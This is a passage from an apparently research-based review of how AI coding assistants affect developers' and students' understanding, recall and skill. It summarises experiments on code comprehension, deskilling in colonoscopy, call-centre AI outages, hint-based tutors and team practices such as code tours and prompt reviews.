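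The model supports this explanation but does not prove it. Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned the tools but not students' understanding, so general ability may explain why students who understood their code also extended it well. The scoring also exaggerated the advantage of good starting code. Students automatically failed the new winning rules if their game still could not detect a win, so they could lose marks twice for an unfinished first task. The overall difference of 3.8 points has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the two effects may not cancel as closely as the estimates suggest.

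### Attention, effort and a quiz that was too easy

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) tested reading code without writing any. Twenty students each read six pieces of Java code, about 30, 45 or 70 lines long. They could ask Google's Gemini anything they liked about half of the pieces. After reading each piece, they answered four multiple-choice questions about it without AI.

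To measure mental effort, the researchers attached a small motor to each student's arm or shoulder. It vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button on their thumb as soon as they felt it. People react more slowly when a task takes up more of their attention. Researchers have often used this method to measure how much a car's controls distract drivers. The method records effort moment by moment, whereas a questionnaire depends on what people notice and remember.

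Reactions were 11.2% slower with AI. Typing a prompt would itself slow reactions, so the researchers removed the periods when students were typing. The difference was 12.7% while students were reading and still 6.9% during the quiz, when nobody had access to Gemini.

White and colleagues think that students who had used AI understood the code less well and so had to work harder in the quiz. They might also have been tired from comparing the code with long answers on a second screen. Research on desirable difficulties shows that more effort isn't necessarily bad for learning. Its effect depends on whether the students were thinking about the code or about how to deal with Gemini, which reaction times cannot show.

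The quiz scores do not show whether AI changed how well students understood the code. They averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without it, but got full marks on roughly half of the pieces of code. A student who would have answered all four questions correctly without AI could not score higher with it, even if they understood more (a ceiling effect). The code also stayed on screen during the quiz, so students could look up some of what they had missed. Harder questions, or the same questions with the code hidden, might have revealed a difference in either direction.

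Students' ratings of effort and difficulty did not differ significantly between the two conditions. White and colleagues conclude that students failed to notice how hard they were working. That is plausible, but ratings from 20 people could easily miss a small difference. The ratings also do not clearly support the first half of the paper's title, since students did not report that reading with AI was easier.

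Most students said they used Gemini for an overview and checked it against the code, but about a quarter said they mostly read its explanations instead. One student who did this found the explanations long and confusing and felt they had missed information that reading the code would have given them.

Assistants designed to explain code may do better than general ones. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a test of Ivie, a tool that places short explanations beside newly generated code. Programmers answered 90.2% of questions correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with an ordinary chatbot in their code editor. Both groups had AI, so the result shows that the form of an explanation matters but doesn't show whether people understand more with AI than without it. *TARS* (2026) reports faster understanding and lower mental effort among 18 people who used an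 assistant that adapted its explanations to them. Its developers have not yet tested it with professionals on real codebases.

### No gain is different from a loss

The five main experiments differ so much that their results cannot be averaged.

| Study | Participants | Code | Tool | Kind of question | Result for understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen | 10 experienced developers | 67,000 lines, unfamiliar | Copilot as an agent, with no comparison group | Explain how you worked and how your solution works | Usually in line with tests passed, but not for 2 of the 10 |
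| Qiao, Shihab and colleagues | 15 graduate students | 3,818 lines, unfamiliar | Copilot, after working without it | Where to make a change, what code does, what removing it would do | 7.27 of 15 with AI, 7.86 without |
| Anderson and colleagues | 10 advanced students with work experience | 35,000 lines, unfamiliar | ChatGPT and the web, or the web alone | Explain and sketch the system | Same ratings in both groups |
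| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | A small game they had just built | Agent or restricted chatbot | Recognise your code, state its purpose, predict the effect of a change | Much lower with the agent, except for predicting changes |
| White and colleagues | 20 students | 30 to 70 lines, unfamiliar | Gemini or no AI | Four multiple-choice questions with the code visible | 3.22 of 4 with AI, 3.23 without |

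Researchers found no gain in understanding in the three experiments that compared people with and without AI on existing code, but these results don't show that understanding stayed the same. Scores varied so widely among the 15 students who used Copilot that the result is consistent with a true loss of two points out of 15 or a true gain of one. A comparison of two separate groups needs about 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (0.5 standard deviations), and Anderson and colleagues had five in each.

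A clear loss appeared only where participants had just produced the code themselves, in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues and, to a smaller degree, in the one by Oertel and colleagues. This may be because people who write a program by hand remember the decisions they made, while people who use an agent lose that advantage. When the code already exists, neither group has such memories, and everyone has to learn by reading. If so, a new hire who uses an agent to explore old code has less to lose than one who uses it to write new code.

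The lack of any gain is still notable, because these participants could have asked for an explanation of any line at any time. Most used AI to finish the task, because the researchers had asked them to finish it. A new hire who sets out to learn the payment system might use the same assistant differently. The students with Copilot also completed more work in the same time. If they learned about as much per hour as before, they learned less from each change, and a junior who completes twice as many changes this way would know less about each one.

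None of these studies tested junior engineers working in a large company codebase over weeks. The longest session was three hours, and even the golf application is much smaller than a codebase of millions of lines. Participants couldn't ask a colleague why the code was written that way and didn't have to maintain it afterwards. Over several weeks, a new hire would return to the same files, forget some of what the assistant had explained, and have to fix some of their own mistakes. One of the students who used Copilot thought that understanding a codebase "comes after working with it for a bit", which these experiments were too short to test.

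## What people can do once the assistance is removed

The best way to measure dependence on an assistant is to take it away, wait, and then compare people who used it with similar people who did not. The Trio trial removed the assistant and made this comparison, but without a waiting period.

The delay before testing matters because a junior engineer has to understand the payment job next month, not just this afternoon, and because it can change the result. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025), students who used ChatGPT or Google did better on their tasks than students with an electronic textbook, but three weeks later all three groups scored about the same. In *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024), students who learned from a book outscored chatbot users straight after studying, but the gap was smaller two weeks later. The early results alone would have overstated AI's benefit in the first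 study and its harm in the second.

### Losing a skill and never forming one

Dependence can arise in two ways. One is losing a skill you already had, which researchers call deskilling. Suppose an experienced engineer scores 80 out of 100 on a test of what changes to the payment job would do, leaves the job to an agent for a year, and then scores 70. If a similar engineer who kept working by hand still scores 80, the first engineer has lost 10 points of skill.

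Suppose a new hire scores 20 in the first week and 50 after three months of working with an assistant, while a similar new hire without one reaches 60. The first new hire has improved by 30 points but is still 10 points below where they could have been. Dependence is this 10-point gap.

Junior engineers have little knowledge of a new codebase to lose, so their main risk is never forming it. They could still lose general skills they learned at university, such as tracing a bug by hand. A before-and-after comparison would show what an experienced engineer had lost, but a new hire who learned less than they would have without AI would still appear to have made progress. The new hire is also unlikely to notice the gap, because they never had the missing knowledge.

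### What students remembered after two days

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested recall immediately and after a delay. The 55 students in their analysis were taking or had just taken their first computer science course at the University of New South Wales. They had 30 minutes to complete three short programs in C. The researchers assigned 29 students to use ChatGPT and 26 to use Google with its AI features switched off.

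Students then answered ten open questions without seeing their code. Some were about general programming concepts and others about details of their own solutions. The students answered the same questions online 48 hours later. Three markers, who did not know which group a student belonged to, graded every answer.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the three programs | 89% | 69% |
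| Average time on the programs | 16 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Recall score straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall score after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their code straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their code after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |

ChatGPT users had lower overall recall, with a fairly large effect size both at first (0.71) and two days later (0.77). One of them, when asked to recall a line they had just submitted, wrote only "Absolutely not". The gap hardly changed over the two days, so ChatGPT users had taken in less while they worked, rather than forgetting faster afterwards.

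The gap did not widen over the two days, although research on effort and memory predicts that it should. Two days is a short delay, and taking the first quiz probably slowed forgetting in both groups (the testing effect). Engineers don't take such a quiz after fixing a bug. Testing half of each group immediately and the other half only after the delay would have avoided this problem.

The web search group may have remembered more simply because they spent eight minutes longer on the programs. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for this, because ChatGPT saved the time and adjusting would have removed part of its effect. Their result therefore describes what happens when people finish early and stop. An engineer could spend the eight minutes reading the code, but could also start the next task.

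Fifteen students pasted the instructions or starter code into ChatGPT and accepted its solution, while the other 14 wrote their own code and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar do not give separate recall scores for these groups, so the second group's recall may have suffered little or not at all. One student asked for hints instead of solutions, but the replies kept repeating and the student ran out of time.

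The quiz tested whether people remembered the problems from the session, not whether they could solve new ones. People easily remember a line they worked out and typed themselves, and forgetting a pasted one may not matter much. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, agent users were far worse than chatbot users at recognising their own code but about as good at predicting what a change to it would do. A new hire who couldn't quote the retry function but knew that refunds depended on it would be in a good position. The UNSW result is good evidence that people remember less of a program when ChatGPT helps write it, but weaker evidence that they become worse programmers.

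### Beginners who showed no loss after a week

An earlier experiment with younger learners found no such loss. Kazemitabaar, Ericson and Chow (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, gave 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 45 Python tasks. Half could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote code from descriptions. On tests a week later, the Codex group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

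Learners who had scored higher on an initial test in Scratch, a visual programming language for children, did significantly better on the later tests if they had used Codex. This suggests that people need some grasp of programming before they can learn from generated code. A computer science graduate understands programming in general, but not the company's payment system.

The design may explain why these learners did better than the university students. Each writing task was paired with one in which learners had to modify code. Someone who has to change a program soon after generating it has a reason to read it, while the UNSW students could submit a solution and move on. The young learners also had far more practice. But with about 35 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss or gain.

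Pooled results from programming education also show little effect on learning. Bergh and Vassar cite a meta-analysis in which students with AI tools finished tasks faster and scored higher on them, but did not learn significantly more or understand the material significantly more easily. The meta-analysis on productivity and learning likewise found no significant gain for programming students when they were tested without AI. Neither result implies that AI generally leaves students worse off. An average near zero could combine gains for students who ask for explanations with losses for those who paste in answers.

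### When a call centre's assistant crashed

The strongest evidence that workers can learn from an AI assistant comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during text chats with customers. Workers could use or ignore the suggestions, and followed 38% of them on average.

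Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled became no more productive and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents who had the assistant from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, which took others eight to ten months to reach. That alone does not show they learned faster, because they may just have been following good suggestions.

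The researchers used technical failures to tell the difference. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer testing how much traffic the system could handle crashed it. The assistant normally made no suggestion in 30–40% of chats, but that morning the share rose to almost 100%. Agents had to keep helping customers without its suggestions.

An agent's improvement since getting the assistant has two parts:

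improvement = what the agent has learned + what the assistant adds at that moment

During an outage, the assistant's suggestions save no time. Suppose an agent's chats took 40 minutes before the assistant arrived, take 35 with it, and take 37 during an outage. The agent has learned enough to save three minutes, and the suggestions save another two. If outage chats took 40 minutes, the agent would have learned nothing, and if they took 45, the agent would have lost skill. Chats also get shorter with ordinary experience, so the comparison has to allow for time in the job. The method works because outages are unrelated to an agent's skill, whereas agents who chose to switch the assistant off might differ from the rest.

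During outages, agents handled chats faster than they had before they got the assistant. They were hardly faster after one month with it, but clearly faster after three. Agents who had followed many of its suggestions from the start improved the most, while those who had mostly ignored them did not improve during outages.

However, during outages chats were 15–25% shorter than before, compared with only 10–15% shorter when the assistant was working. Losing a useful tool should not make people faster, so the outages may have coincided with easier chats. Such a coincidence would not readily explain why the improvement grew over three months, but outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

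Brynjolfsson and colleagues also could tell only how long chats took during outages, not whether agents solved customers' problems. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomized experiment with customer-service agents on the Alibaba shopping platform, an AI assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings but did not reduce how often customers had to try again, which was the objective measure of quality. Faster chats during an outage could likewise mean that agents had learned to sound fluent rather than to understand the problem better.

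The outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, so they show what agents could do just after losing the assistant, not what they would remember a month later. Even so, this is the only one of these studies that followed people for months in their own jobs and found that they performed better during a loss of AI than they had before they started using it.

### Consultants who gained results but not knowledge

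In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a less encouraging result from an experiment with management consultants. They analysed 487 staff of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), each of whom completed two of three data science tasks: writing Python code to clean and combine data, a statistics task, and predicting football results. Each task had a 90-minute limit. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics.

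The researchers randomly gave some consultants ChatGPT and a short training session on it. The others got training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49, 20 and 18 percentage points higher on the three tasks. On the coding task, they did almost as well as BCG's data scientists working without AI.

Afterwards everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the consultants who had used it did no better than the others. On individual questions they ranged from 5 points ahead to 7.5 points behind, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In a 2024 Fortune article, the researchers wrote that the tool had "augmented" the consultants without "reskilling" them. They compared it to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes a person stronger only while it is on.

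Without ChatGPT, the consultants did about as well as people who had never had it, so this is not evidence of dependence. They had produced much better work with it and learned no less. But the same result would be disappointing for a junior engineer if a manager took the better work as a sign that the junior could now do it alone.

The five questions were also a weak test of learning. One was about the probability of three heads in three coin tosses, and 91% of the comparison group got it right, so ChatGPT users had little room to do better. The other four covered only a small part of what the tasks required. Everyone answered the questions straight after the tasks. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that skills take practice and that longer use might have a different effect.

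Using ChatGPT did make the consultants too confident that it could answer some questions. When researchers asked how likely it was to answer various questions correctly, people who had just used it gave estimates 5 to 10 points higher than the comparison group's for four questions it could not answer. A new hire who becomes overconfident in the same way after a few good answers about the code would be more likely to believe an invented reason for the three retries.

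### Doctors who found fewer growths

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. Each had done more than 2,000, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and the doctors then used it on some days and not on others.

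Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that doctors came to rely on the AI's marks and paid less attention without them.

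Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors were therefore busier and may have seen different kinds of patients, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which would happen even without any loss of skill if those centres had been lucky in the first period (regression to the mean).

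Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% of those they had done without it a few months earlier. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as many randomized trials report, something other than AI use may have reduced detection in the second period. The data also fit the explanation of Budzyń and colleagues, who suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had made the doctors worse on the days without it.

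In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have redirected their skill rather than just lost it. A doctor who spends less effort scanning for growths may spend more on examining the whole surface of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this safe only if hospitals also maintain doctors' ability to work without AI. In their reply, the Polish researchers said they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

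### A follow-up in Norway

A larger study did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 earlier examinations. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

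| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change between the first phase, before the doctors had AI, and the last, after it was removed. The odds of finding a growth were 3% higher in the last phase, with a margin of error from 21% lower to 34% higher. Without that adjustment, the group seems to have kept more than half of the improvement. This is misleading because the three doctors who had found the most growths at the start did 41% of the examinations in the first phase and 71% in the last, which raised the average.

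The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary and end once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had changed their habits more than they had lost ability. An engineer who uses an assistant every day and loses it for an afternoon is closer to the Polish case. The two research teams had a member in common, Yuichi Mori, but used different AI systems and measures of detection. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline either.

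The less experienced doctors are the closest medical equivalent to junior engineers. They were no better at finding growths in the last phase than in the first, even though the phases were on average 17 months apart. No group trained entirely without AI, so the study cannot show whether they would otherwise have improved. This means it could detect the loss of a skill but miss a failure to develop one. The doctors may also have had little room to improve, since earlier research found that trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 examinations.

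### Which cases resemble a junior engineer's questions

The customer-service agents read advice, decided whether to use it and saw how the customer reacted. A junior engineer works in much the same way when they ask an AI how failed charges affect refunds, write the change themselves and watch what the tests do. A junior who pastes in the task and accepts the AI's solution is more like the 15 UNSW students who did the same with ChatGPT. This difference could explain why the customer-service agents learned and many of the students did not.

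This explanation fits the consultants less well. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could not solve them alone, which meant the consultants had to work with its advice, yet they learned nothing measurable. But they had only a few hours. The customer-service agents also showed hardly any improvement during outages in their first month, even though they had many chances to practise because half of all chats were about just two topics. An experiment that lasts an afternoon could miss learning that builds up over months of similar questions.

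Junior engineers ask some questions often and others rarely. A new hire will repeatedly look up how the team writes tests and may soon stop needing to ask. They may ask only once how the payment job cancels an order, and could have forgotten the answer by the time they need it again.

The customer-service agents who followed the most suggestions improved the most, whereas developers who accepted the most AI-generated code generally understood it least. This may be partly because a suggested reply is only a few sentences long, so an agent is likely to read it before sending it and can use the same approach with the next customer. Developers can run generated code without reading it. Agents also chose how many suggestions to follow, so those who followed the most may have been the most eager to learn.

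In the endoscopy studies, the AI marked growths without anyone asking, which is closer to a code editor highlighting likely mistakes than to a junior engineer asking an AI questions. An engineer who gets used to the highlights might read unmarked code less carefully, and this risk may be greater for senior engineers, who have more skill to lose.

A software company could test whether engineers have learned from its coding assistant by comparing how long they take to diagnose faults when the assistant is down with how long they took before they had it. This comparison would be harder than in a call centre, because engineers can switch to another assistant or put off difficult work until theirs is running again. Urgent faults, such as a payment job that charges customers twice, would be the most informative because engineers can't put them off.

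## Trials of assistants and team practices meant to protect learning

Teams can change how newcomers use the assistants they have, and companies can build assistants that hold back answers. Researchers have tested several such assistants on students, but most team practices come from engineers' experience and have had little testing.

### Hints instead of answers in school mathematics

The clearest comparison comes from a trial with nearly a thousand mathematics students in Turkish secondary schools, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model (GPT-4) but had instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints. The third had only their notes and textbook.

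The students were in grades nine to eleven, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. Teachers first reviewed a lesson with the whole class, which then practised for 90 minutes using the method researchers had randomly assigned to it. Afterwards, everyone took an exam without any help. Each class did this four times, with a different topic each time.

During practice, students' grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. In the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. GPT Tutor's hints removed most of this harm, but the public broadcaster KQED reported that students who had used it did no better on the exam than those who had practised without AI.

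These percentages are relative. If students without AI averaged 30 points out of 100 in both practice and the exam, GPT Base users would average about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and GPT Tutor users about 68 and 30. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would overestimate how much GPT Tutor had helped students learn.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and drew on teachers' knowledge of the problems, so the trial cannot show how much of the protection came from each. The distinction matters for a codebase because an assistant can only hint at an answer it has. It could guide the new hire to what happens after the third failed charge, but not to why there are three attempts, because nobody wrote that down.

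### Tutors for programming students

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of the field, summarises a similar comparison by Bassner and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. They randomly assigned 452 beginners to do a 90-minute Java exercise with ChatGPT, with no AI, or with Iris, a tutor that gives advice but not solutions. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but on a supervised test without AI, neither had learned more than the no-AI group. The differences were close to zero, at −0.07 standard deviations for Iris and −0.01 for ChatGPT.

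Mayr (2026) reports in *Knowledge Markers* that students with AI were also less frustrated, but no better at understanding code. Lower frustration has some value if it stops beginners from giving up. But ChatGPT did no visible harm in this trial, so there was none for Iris to prevent. The researchers excluded 177 of the 452 students from the analysis, which could have made the groups less alike. With about 90 students in each group, they could also have missed a modest gain or loss.

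Requiring learners to give an explanation may protect learning better than withholding the solution. Mayr describes an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which novices had to find and fix a race condition after any AI help was suddenly switched off. A race condition is a fault that depends on the order of events, such as two copies of a payment job charging the same card at the same moment. The fault was fixed by 18 of the 26 novices who had worked without AI, 16 of the 26 who could use AI only after explaining what they intended to do, and 6 of the 26 who had used it freely.

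The gap between 16 and 6 would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if the groups were alike at the start, while 18 and 16 differ by only two people. Free use therefore seems to have left novices much less able to repair the fault, and having to explain their intentions seems to have prevented most of that effect. They still had most of the AI's help, since anyone with a plan could use it.

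Making learners wait for AI help is less promising. In an experiment in Berlin, 334 university students studied economics texts for 25 minutes, either with an AI tutor throughout, with the tutor only after ten minutes of reading alone, or with just the text. On a test without the tutor, those who had it throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text, and 0.21 higher than those who had to wait. The tutor answered from the texts, and the students had no task besides learning. Their situation was much like that of a new hire who sets aside an hour to understand the payment code, and unlike that of one who has to fix it by noon.

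### Teaching people to ask for explanations

Another approach is to train users without changing the assistant. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, tested this in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga. They taught students to write requests that get the AI to explain and guide rather than give the answer, which they call learning-oriented prompting.

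A full request of this kind states the role the AI should play, the learner's level, the problem, what the learner finds difficult, what the AI must not reveal and how it should teach. For example, the new hire might ask an agent to act as a mentor to someone who knows Python but not payments, and point it to the nightly job. They would say they cannot follow what happens after the third failure, and ask the agent to pose one question at a time instead of giving the answer.

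The researchers randomly assigned all 1,024 students on the course to one of four kinds of instruction, and analysed data from the 431 who completed every stage. Before the instruction, students' prompts earned an average of 24% of the available marks. Most students already described the problem and what they found difficult, but hardly any stated their level or told the AI what to hold back.

| Instruction | Typical time (minutes) | Gain in prompt score straight afterwards (points) | Gain after six weeks (points) | Final exam score |
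|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor | 0.9 | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Comic stories with example prompts | 3.1 | 39 | 15 | 70.8% |
| Choosing each part of a prompt from three options | 11.1 | 45 | 17 | 69.1% |
| Choosing each part, then writing it with automated feedback | 36.9 | 51 | 24 | 71.0% |

Students took the six-week test on paper during the final exam, without AI. They had to write a prompt that would help someone learn about a database topic the course had not covered, so the test measured whether they remembered how to write such a prompt. The exam itself measured programming, and its scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The data rule out differences much larger than 7.6 points but not smaller ones. Because every group had some instruction, the trial also cannot show whether any of it was better than none.

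Even the gains in prompting may be overstated. The marking scheme rewarded the same six parts of a prompt that the longer lessons taught, so a student who asked a sensible question without giving the AI a role lost marks. Immediately after reading the comics, students gained 48 points for stating the AI's role, but six weeks later they had kept only 5 of those points.

Students in every group reported asking AI for this kind of help more than once a week on average, but Xiao and colleagues had no records of what the students typed. The researchers suspect that exam results depend on how often students use such prompts and what they do with the replies. In the Trio trial, however, developers who asked for explanations did as well as those who had no AI, perhaps because they were already stronger. If so, teaching weaker developers to ask the same questions would not give them the same results.

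### A place to run and repair code

Telling a model to behave like a teacher is the easiest way to build a tutor, but it may not work. *AI Cosmos* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University, compared three ways of using the same model to learn competitive programming. One group used an ordinary chatbot. Another used a chatbot instructed to teach and not to supply complete solutions. The third used AI Cosmos, the research team's own system, which had the same restriction but also let learners run and debug their code alongside the AI.

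Participants, mostly first-year students, had two training sessions. In each, they solved one problem with the AI, a second with help only if they needed it, and a third alone. A week later they attempted two new problems. AI Cosmos users averaged 68.0 out of 100, chatbot users 61.5, and users of the teacher version 49.8. With 17 to 19 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20).

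The two experts who had written the problems also graded each program without knowing which group it came from. They looked for a substantially complete and correct version of the method taught in the training, since a program can earn marks without one. AI Cosmos users produced one for an average of 1.11 of the two problems, compared with 0.76 for chatbot users and 0.50 for the teacher group. Only the difference between the AI Cosmos and teacher groups was statistically significant. The automatic scoring gave credit to programs by AI Cosmos users and chatbot users about equally often.

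Learners who cannot get a solution may need another way to check whether their own attempt works. That would explain why the teacher version did worst, but the trial supports this explanation only weakly. Only 54 of the 140 recruits completed the trial, there was no group without AI, and the team was testing its own product. The main account of the final test also does not explicitly state that AI was switched off, although the team presents the results as evidence of what learners could do independently.

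The team ran a second trial with 111 students preparing for a law exam. AI Cosmos users improved by 22.8 points, compared with 18.5 for the teacher version and 15.7 for the ordinary chatbot. Only the difference between AI Cosmos and the chatbot was significant, so again the instruction to teach had no detectable benefit on its own. Four weeks later, among the 54 students who took another test, the groups no longer differed significantly.

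### Learning modes in commercial tools

AI companies have added learning modes to their products. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Code a learning style that leaves small pieces of code for the user to write, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT a study mode that asks guiding questions. Feng and colleagues mention learning modes that keep track of earlier sessions.

The trials with students tested similar ideas, but not these products or working engineers. They suggest that the details of a learning mode matter. A mode that only tells the model to act as a teacher resembles the version that did worst in the Tsinghua programming trial. Claude Code's learning style is more like AI Cosmos, because the person has to write working code. If it left the new hire to write what the payment job does after the last retry, they would have to find out that the order gets cancelled, but they would learn very little from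 formatting a log message.

An engineer can also leave a learning mode at any time, whereas the mathematics students could not switch from GPT Tutor to GPT Base. Trials in which researchers choose the tool therefore provide little evidence of how long people would keep using a slower one.

### Code tours

A code tour is a series of stops in a codebase, each with an explanation of the lines on screen. Google has used code tours to train new engineers. In LACY, a tool that Kara and colleagues built with Beko, an expert chooses what a tour should cover, an AI model drafts it, and the expert corrects the draft and adds knowledge that isn't in the code. Newcomers can attach questions to a stop, and the expert answers when convenient. Experts can also record themselves explaining code to a colleague live, and the AI turns the recording into a tour.

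This helps with two of the difficulties that keep newcomers from asking questions. Of the five developers who tested LACY, four said in a survey that they were reluctant to interrupt colleagues, and four said they were unsure what to ask. A tour answers questions newcomers would not have known to ask, and it can preserve the reason for a decision after the person who made it has left.

The test used a program from 2007 that sends Beko's payments to banks. It has more than 30,000 lines, and the two people who knew it well had become managers. The five developers, three of them new hires, each studied one feature with an expert's tour and another with a tour made only by AI. The researchers varied the order and swapped the features between participants. Developers averaged 83% on a quiz after the expert's tours and 57% after the AI's, and finished the expert's tours about ten minutes sooner.

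However, the expert who prepared the tours also prepared the quizzes, so the questions probably matched those tours better. A second expert, who did not know which tour each person had taken, rated their spoken explanations almost equally, at 79% and 76.8%. With five people, neither result is precise. Nobody worked without a tour or had a live walkthrough, so the study cannot show whether tours teach more than reading the code or asking a colleague.

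The case for tours is stronger when it comes to saving experts' time. A tour took an expert about 30 minutes to make, while a live walkthrough took 20. Because a tour can be reused, it takes less expert time per newcomer once at least two people use it, although rewriting it when the code changes would add to that time. All five developers also expected to ask fewer questions afterwards. That would save experts more time, but it could also remove conversations in which both sides would have learned something.

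### Reviewing prompts and working in pairs

Feng and colleagues propose adding prompt reviews to ordinary code reviews. The junior would describe the problem and the expected result, pick out two or three prompts that shaped the solution, and write a short explanation of why they chose it. The explanation is probably the most useful part for learning, because writing it makes the junior recall and justify the decision. A senior could then ask a follow-up question, such as what would happen to refunds if the retry limit rose.

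Prompt review would add to reviewers' reading, which is already heavy because AI produces so much code. Feng and colleagues also recognise that juniors may not want to show their false starts. Prompt review could bring back the embarrassment that asking an AI had removed. In the earlier example, asking the assistant what happens after the third failed charge saved the new hire 19 minutes on average. If hiding that question from a senior is worth more than 19 minutes to them, they will not ask it, or they will ask it somewhere the senior cannot look. Letting juniors choose which prompts to show reduces this risk, but it also lets them hide the questions a mentor would learn most from.

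One senior's company already collects useful prompts in a shared document. Feng and colleagues did not test whether reviewing prompts helps juniors learn, and leave that to future research.

Two of the seniors preferred to sit with the junior, using the AI together if necessary. In pair programming, two people work on the same code at once, so the senior sees the junior hesitate and the junior sees where the senior looks first, neither of which appears in a prompt history. The study of engineers who sat near their teammates offers some indirect support for this practice. Those engineers got more feedback and wrote better code, but the study did not test pairing.

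Pairing takes a senior's time, so it matters whether a person teaches better than an AI. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, and found that learners gained about equally from both. It counted gains as equivalent if they differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. This suggests that teams need not use seniors' time for general lessons, such as how to write a retry loop. The finding does not extend to questions such as why a team limits retries to three, because teaching for the GRE requires no private team knowledge.

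### Writing answers into shared files

Coding agents can read instruction files that a team keeps with its code, often named `AGENTS.md` or similar. When an agent gets something wrong, an engineer can add the correction to the file so that the agent has it next time. *Why Senior Java Developers Are Using AI Coding Tools Wrong* (Eisele, 2026) summarises a talk by Aleksander Stensby, who calls this gradual teaching of tools "compounding engineering" and compares it to training a junior developer.

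Suppose the colleague tells the new hire that the bank charges a fee after the third attempt. If the new hire writes that down, the agent can give the real reason to the next person who asks instead of inventing one.

It is less clear that the file helps people learn. The new hire who finds out the reason and writes it down probably remembers it, but everyone after them gets a ready-made answer. A wrong entry would also mislead the whole team, and would be more convincing than a guess because the agent could cite the team's own file. Eisele points out that a model's context, the text it can take in at once, fills up quickly, so the file cannot hold every decision. A comment beside the retry setting would reach both the agent and anyone reading the code. Eisele's article is about getting better code from the tools and gives no evidence on what people learn.

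### Whether slower methods survive deadlines

Nearly all these methods take longer than asking AI for the answer, and engineers under pressure may drop them. Two of the juniors Feng and colleagues observed preferred to use the agent only for questions, but let it edit the code when time was short. Employers add to the pressure when they judge people by how much they use AI or set deadlines on the assumption that they will use it.

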